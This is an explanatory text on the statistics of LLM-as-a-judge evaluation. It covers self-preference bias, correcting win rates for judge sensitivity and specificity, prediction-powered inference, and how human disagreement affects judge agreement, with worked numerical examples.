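Judges can agree closely with human annotators when the task is narrow. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used the same rubric as three annotators and matched their majority label on 91% and 92% of about 1,000 answers, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.87. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with only 68% of human votes on open-ended chats from Chatbot Arena. Part of the disagreement comes from the votes, since each records one visitor's choice, made without a rubric.

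### Judges related to the models or their training data

A judge might favor its own answers, a tendency called self-preference or self-enhancement bias. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not show whether the models had this bias. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

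A judge does not always favor models from its own family. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large mark answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Gemma 4's marks put Gemma 3 11.5 points behind, and Mistral's put it 12.7 points behind. The result covers only one pair of models, and the questions had known answers, so it is weak evidence about judges' preferences among chat answers.

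In preference tuning, the more common problem is a judge that also labelled the training pairs, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Such a judge can favor a model trained with DPO over one trained with SFT on human-written answers, because only the DPO model has learned the judge's preferences. Ivison and colleagues suspected this effect in their AlpacaEval scores, but their experiment wasn't designed to isolate it. A direct test would have two judges label the same pairs, train one copy of a model on each set of labels, and then have people and both judges compare the copies. If each judge favored the copy trained on its own labels more than people did, using the same judge for labelling and evaluation would be inflating the win rates.

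Switching to another company's judge may not solve the problem, because judges can share preferences. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human votes on Chatbot Arena prompts 87% of the time and Claude-v1 84%. If their disagreements with people had been independent, the two judges would have agreed with each other about 75% of the time, but they agreed 95% of the time. Some of this overlap must come from careless human votes, which make both judges look wrong on the same pairs, and each figure covers a slightly different set of pairs.

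### How judge error changes a win rate

Let $\theta$ be the true win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer method A to method B, and ignore ties. Suppose the judge recognizes a true win for A with probability $a$ and a true loss with probability $b$. (In medical testing these are the sensitivity and specificity of a test.) The judge reports a win for A either when A won and the judge noticed, or when A lost and the judge erred. The observed win rate is therefore

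$$p = a\theta + (1-b)(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = (a+b-1)\theta + 1 - b$, and solving for the true win rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. The correction requires $a + b$ to be greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge's verdict is unrelated to what people prefer, and no correction is possible.

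Suppose two methods are equally good, so $\theta$ is 0.5, and the judge has $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.75$. It might miss more of A's losses because A writes longer answers. The observed win rate is

$$0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

The two methods are equally good, but the measured split is 55 to 45 in favor of A. On 805 prompts, this would count as a statistically significant win for A, and adding prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. The correction gives the true win rate, $(0.55 + 0.75 - 1)/0.6 = 0.5$.

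With this judge, the observed win rate is $0.25 + 0.6\theta$. This overstates true win rates below 62.5%, understates those above, and shrinks a true difference of 10 points between two methods to 6. But if $a$ and $b$ are the same for every method, a higher true win rate always produces a higher observed one, so the ranking is still correct.

This helps explain how a judge can often misjudge individual pairs but still rank models well. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post on Frick and colleagues' research, reports that no judge matched more than 68.6% of individual votes on hard prompts. Yet some judges ranked the 20 models almost as people did, with rank correlations up to 0.97.

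The same research suggests that ranking models well is not enough for tuning. Frick and colleagues tuned models using DPO with nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on individual human preferences best predicted how well people liked the tuned model, while its accuracy in ranking existing models had almost no predictive value.

### Error rates from the wrong models

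A judge's $a$ and $b$ depend on what each method writes, because a wrong answer in a confident tone is harder to catch than an obvious blunder. In the DPO paper's human check, for example, GPT-4 with the simple prompt apparently recognized 77% of DPO's losses to PPO but 94% of SFT's. Correcting DPO's observed win rate of 47% with the error rates for SFT would give 84%, far above the volunteers' 58%.

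Fiedler shows that using a borrowed correction can be worse than using no correction. With Mistral as the judge on the biology questions, $a + b - 1$ was only 0.09 for Gemma 3 but 0.38 for Qwen. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen, in points.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
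| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

With shared error rates, the 95% intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero, so the correction made a false result look well supported. With separate rates, the intervals were so wide that they were almost useless, running from −64 to +53 points for Mistral. Fiedler recommends publishing $a + b - 1$ for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any corrected comparison. Even that doesn't guarantee a good result, because on mathematics questions the two models' error rates did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but sharing them still produced a false lead for Qwen.

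Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates also hold for types of data on which they weren't measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, then corrected the resulting percentages using the model's error rates on a human-labelled sample. That sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, and the paper acknowledges that applying the rates to such pairs was an untested assumption.

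Error rates can also go out of date. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that some judges graded much more harshly than others. It also found that providers changed their models without notice and withdrew some during the study. Researchers who use a commercial judge therefore need to measure its errors at about the same time as the win rates.

### What the correction costs

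In practice, $a$ and $b$ are estimates from pairs that people have also judged, and their uncertainty widens the interval. Suppose the judge compares $n$ pairs, and people have labelled $m_1$ other pairs as wins for A and $m_0$ as losses. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected win rate, which implies a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{a+b-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 a(1-a)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 b(1-b)}{m_0}}$$

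The terms under the root come from the limited number of judged pairs and the errors in estimating $a$ and $b$. Dividing by $a + b - 1$ magnifies all of them when the judge is weak.

In the example with 805 prompts, the standard error would be 2.9 points if we knew $a$ and $b$ exactly. If we estimate them from 100 human-labelled wins and 100 human-labelled losses, it rises to 5.5 points, and the interval runs from 39% to 61%. Calculating the win rate directly from 200 human labels, without the judge, would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

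Lee and colleagues work out a condition for their correction to beat using the human labels alone. For an evenly matched pair of methods and a judge with $a = b$, the condition requires both $a$ and $b$ to be at least about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval.

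### Combining human and judge labels

The correction is wasteful because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. The labels also contain direct evidence about the win rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. Its refined version, PPI++, estimates the win rate as

$$\hat\theta = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{p}_{\text{all}} - \bar{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

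Here $\bar{y}$ is the win rate according to people on a labelled sample, $\bar{p}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the win rate according to the judge on the same sample, and $\bar{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the win rate according to the judge on a much larger set. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's.

Suppose people prefer method A on 48% of 200 labelled pairs. The judge prefers A on 54% of those pairs and on 55% of the larger set, so the labelled sample was slightly unfavorable to A. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, the estimate rises from 48% to 48.6%. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both of its win rates equally. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's, $\lambda$ goes to zero and the estimate is just the human win rate.

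The possible saving has a limit. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between human and judge verdicts on individual pairs. With the best $\lambda$ and unlimited judge verdicts, the variance of the estimate is $(1-\rho^2)$ times the variance from human labels alone. A sample of $m$ human labels is then worth

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the two methods are evenly matched and the judge agrees with people equally often on wins and losses, $\rho$ is one less than twice the agreement rate.

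| Judge's agreement with people | Value of 200 human labels |
|---|---|
| 68% | 230 |
| 75% | 267 |
| 85% | 392 |
| 95% | 1,053 |

At 68% agreement, which GPT-5.2 reached on Arena votes, a million judge verdicts would replace about 30 human labels. At 85%, the judge roughly halves the number of human labels needed. These figures apply to this simplified case, and a judge can save more labels when one method clearly wins on some recognizable kind of prompt.

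PPI++ needs human labels for the methods being compared, on a random sample of the same kinds of prompts. Lee and colleagues note that it is biased if the labelled sample has a different share of true wins than the evaluation data, while their own correction still works as long as $a$ and $b$ stay the same. Fresh labels are usually safer for comparing two tuning methods, because different methods produce different errors. PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but it too was inaccurate with the weak biology judges. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

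Newer versions relax some of these requirements. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can allow those rates to differ between groups of answers.

### When people disagree

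Defenders of model judges reply that human labels are noisy too. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of them had probably made mistakes, but a fluent explanation might also persuade people who were right.

Random mistakes in human labels affect every method that relies on those labels. If A is truly better on 60% of prompts and people mislabel 10% of pairs at random, A's win rate in the labels is 58%. Correcting the judge against these labels can at best recover the 58%.

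Other disagreements come from reasonable differences in preference rather than mistakes. One reader wants a short answer about the sky, and another wants the remark about sunsets. Usami and colleagues cite Guerdan and colleagues (2025), who separate a judge's errors from cases in which several ratings are defensible. If the aim is to learn what share of people prefer a method, the win rate should reflect this kind of disagreement.

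If 80% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, two random people agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), while a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore have agreed with people in 2023 more often than they agreed with each other without being a better judge than a careful person.

A judge that always picks the answer most people prefer can still report a very wrong win rate. If 60% of people prefer A's answer on every prompt, this judge gives A a win rate of 100%. Measured against individual votes, it has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the correction would divide by zero. PPI++ would give the judge's verdicts no weight and return the human win rate of about 60%. Researchers could detect the problem by collecting several votes on each pair and comparing the judge's verdicts with the share of people who chose each answer.
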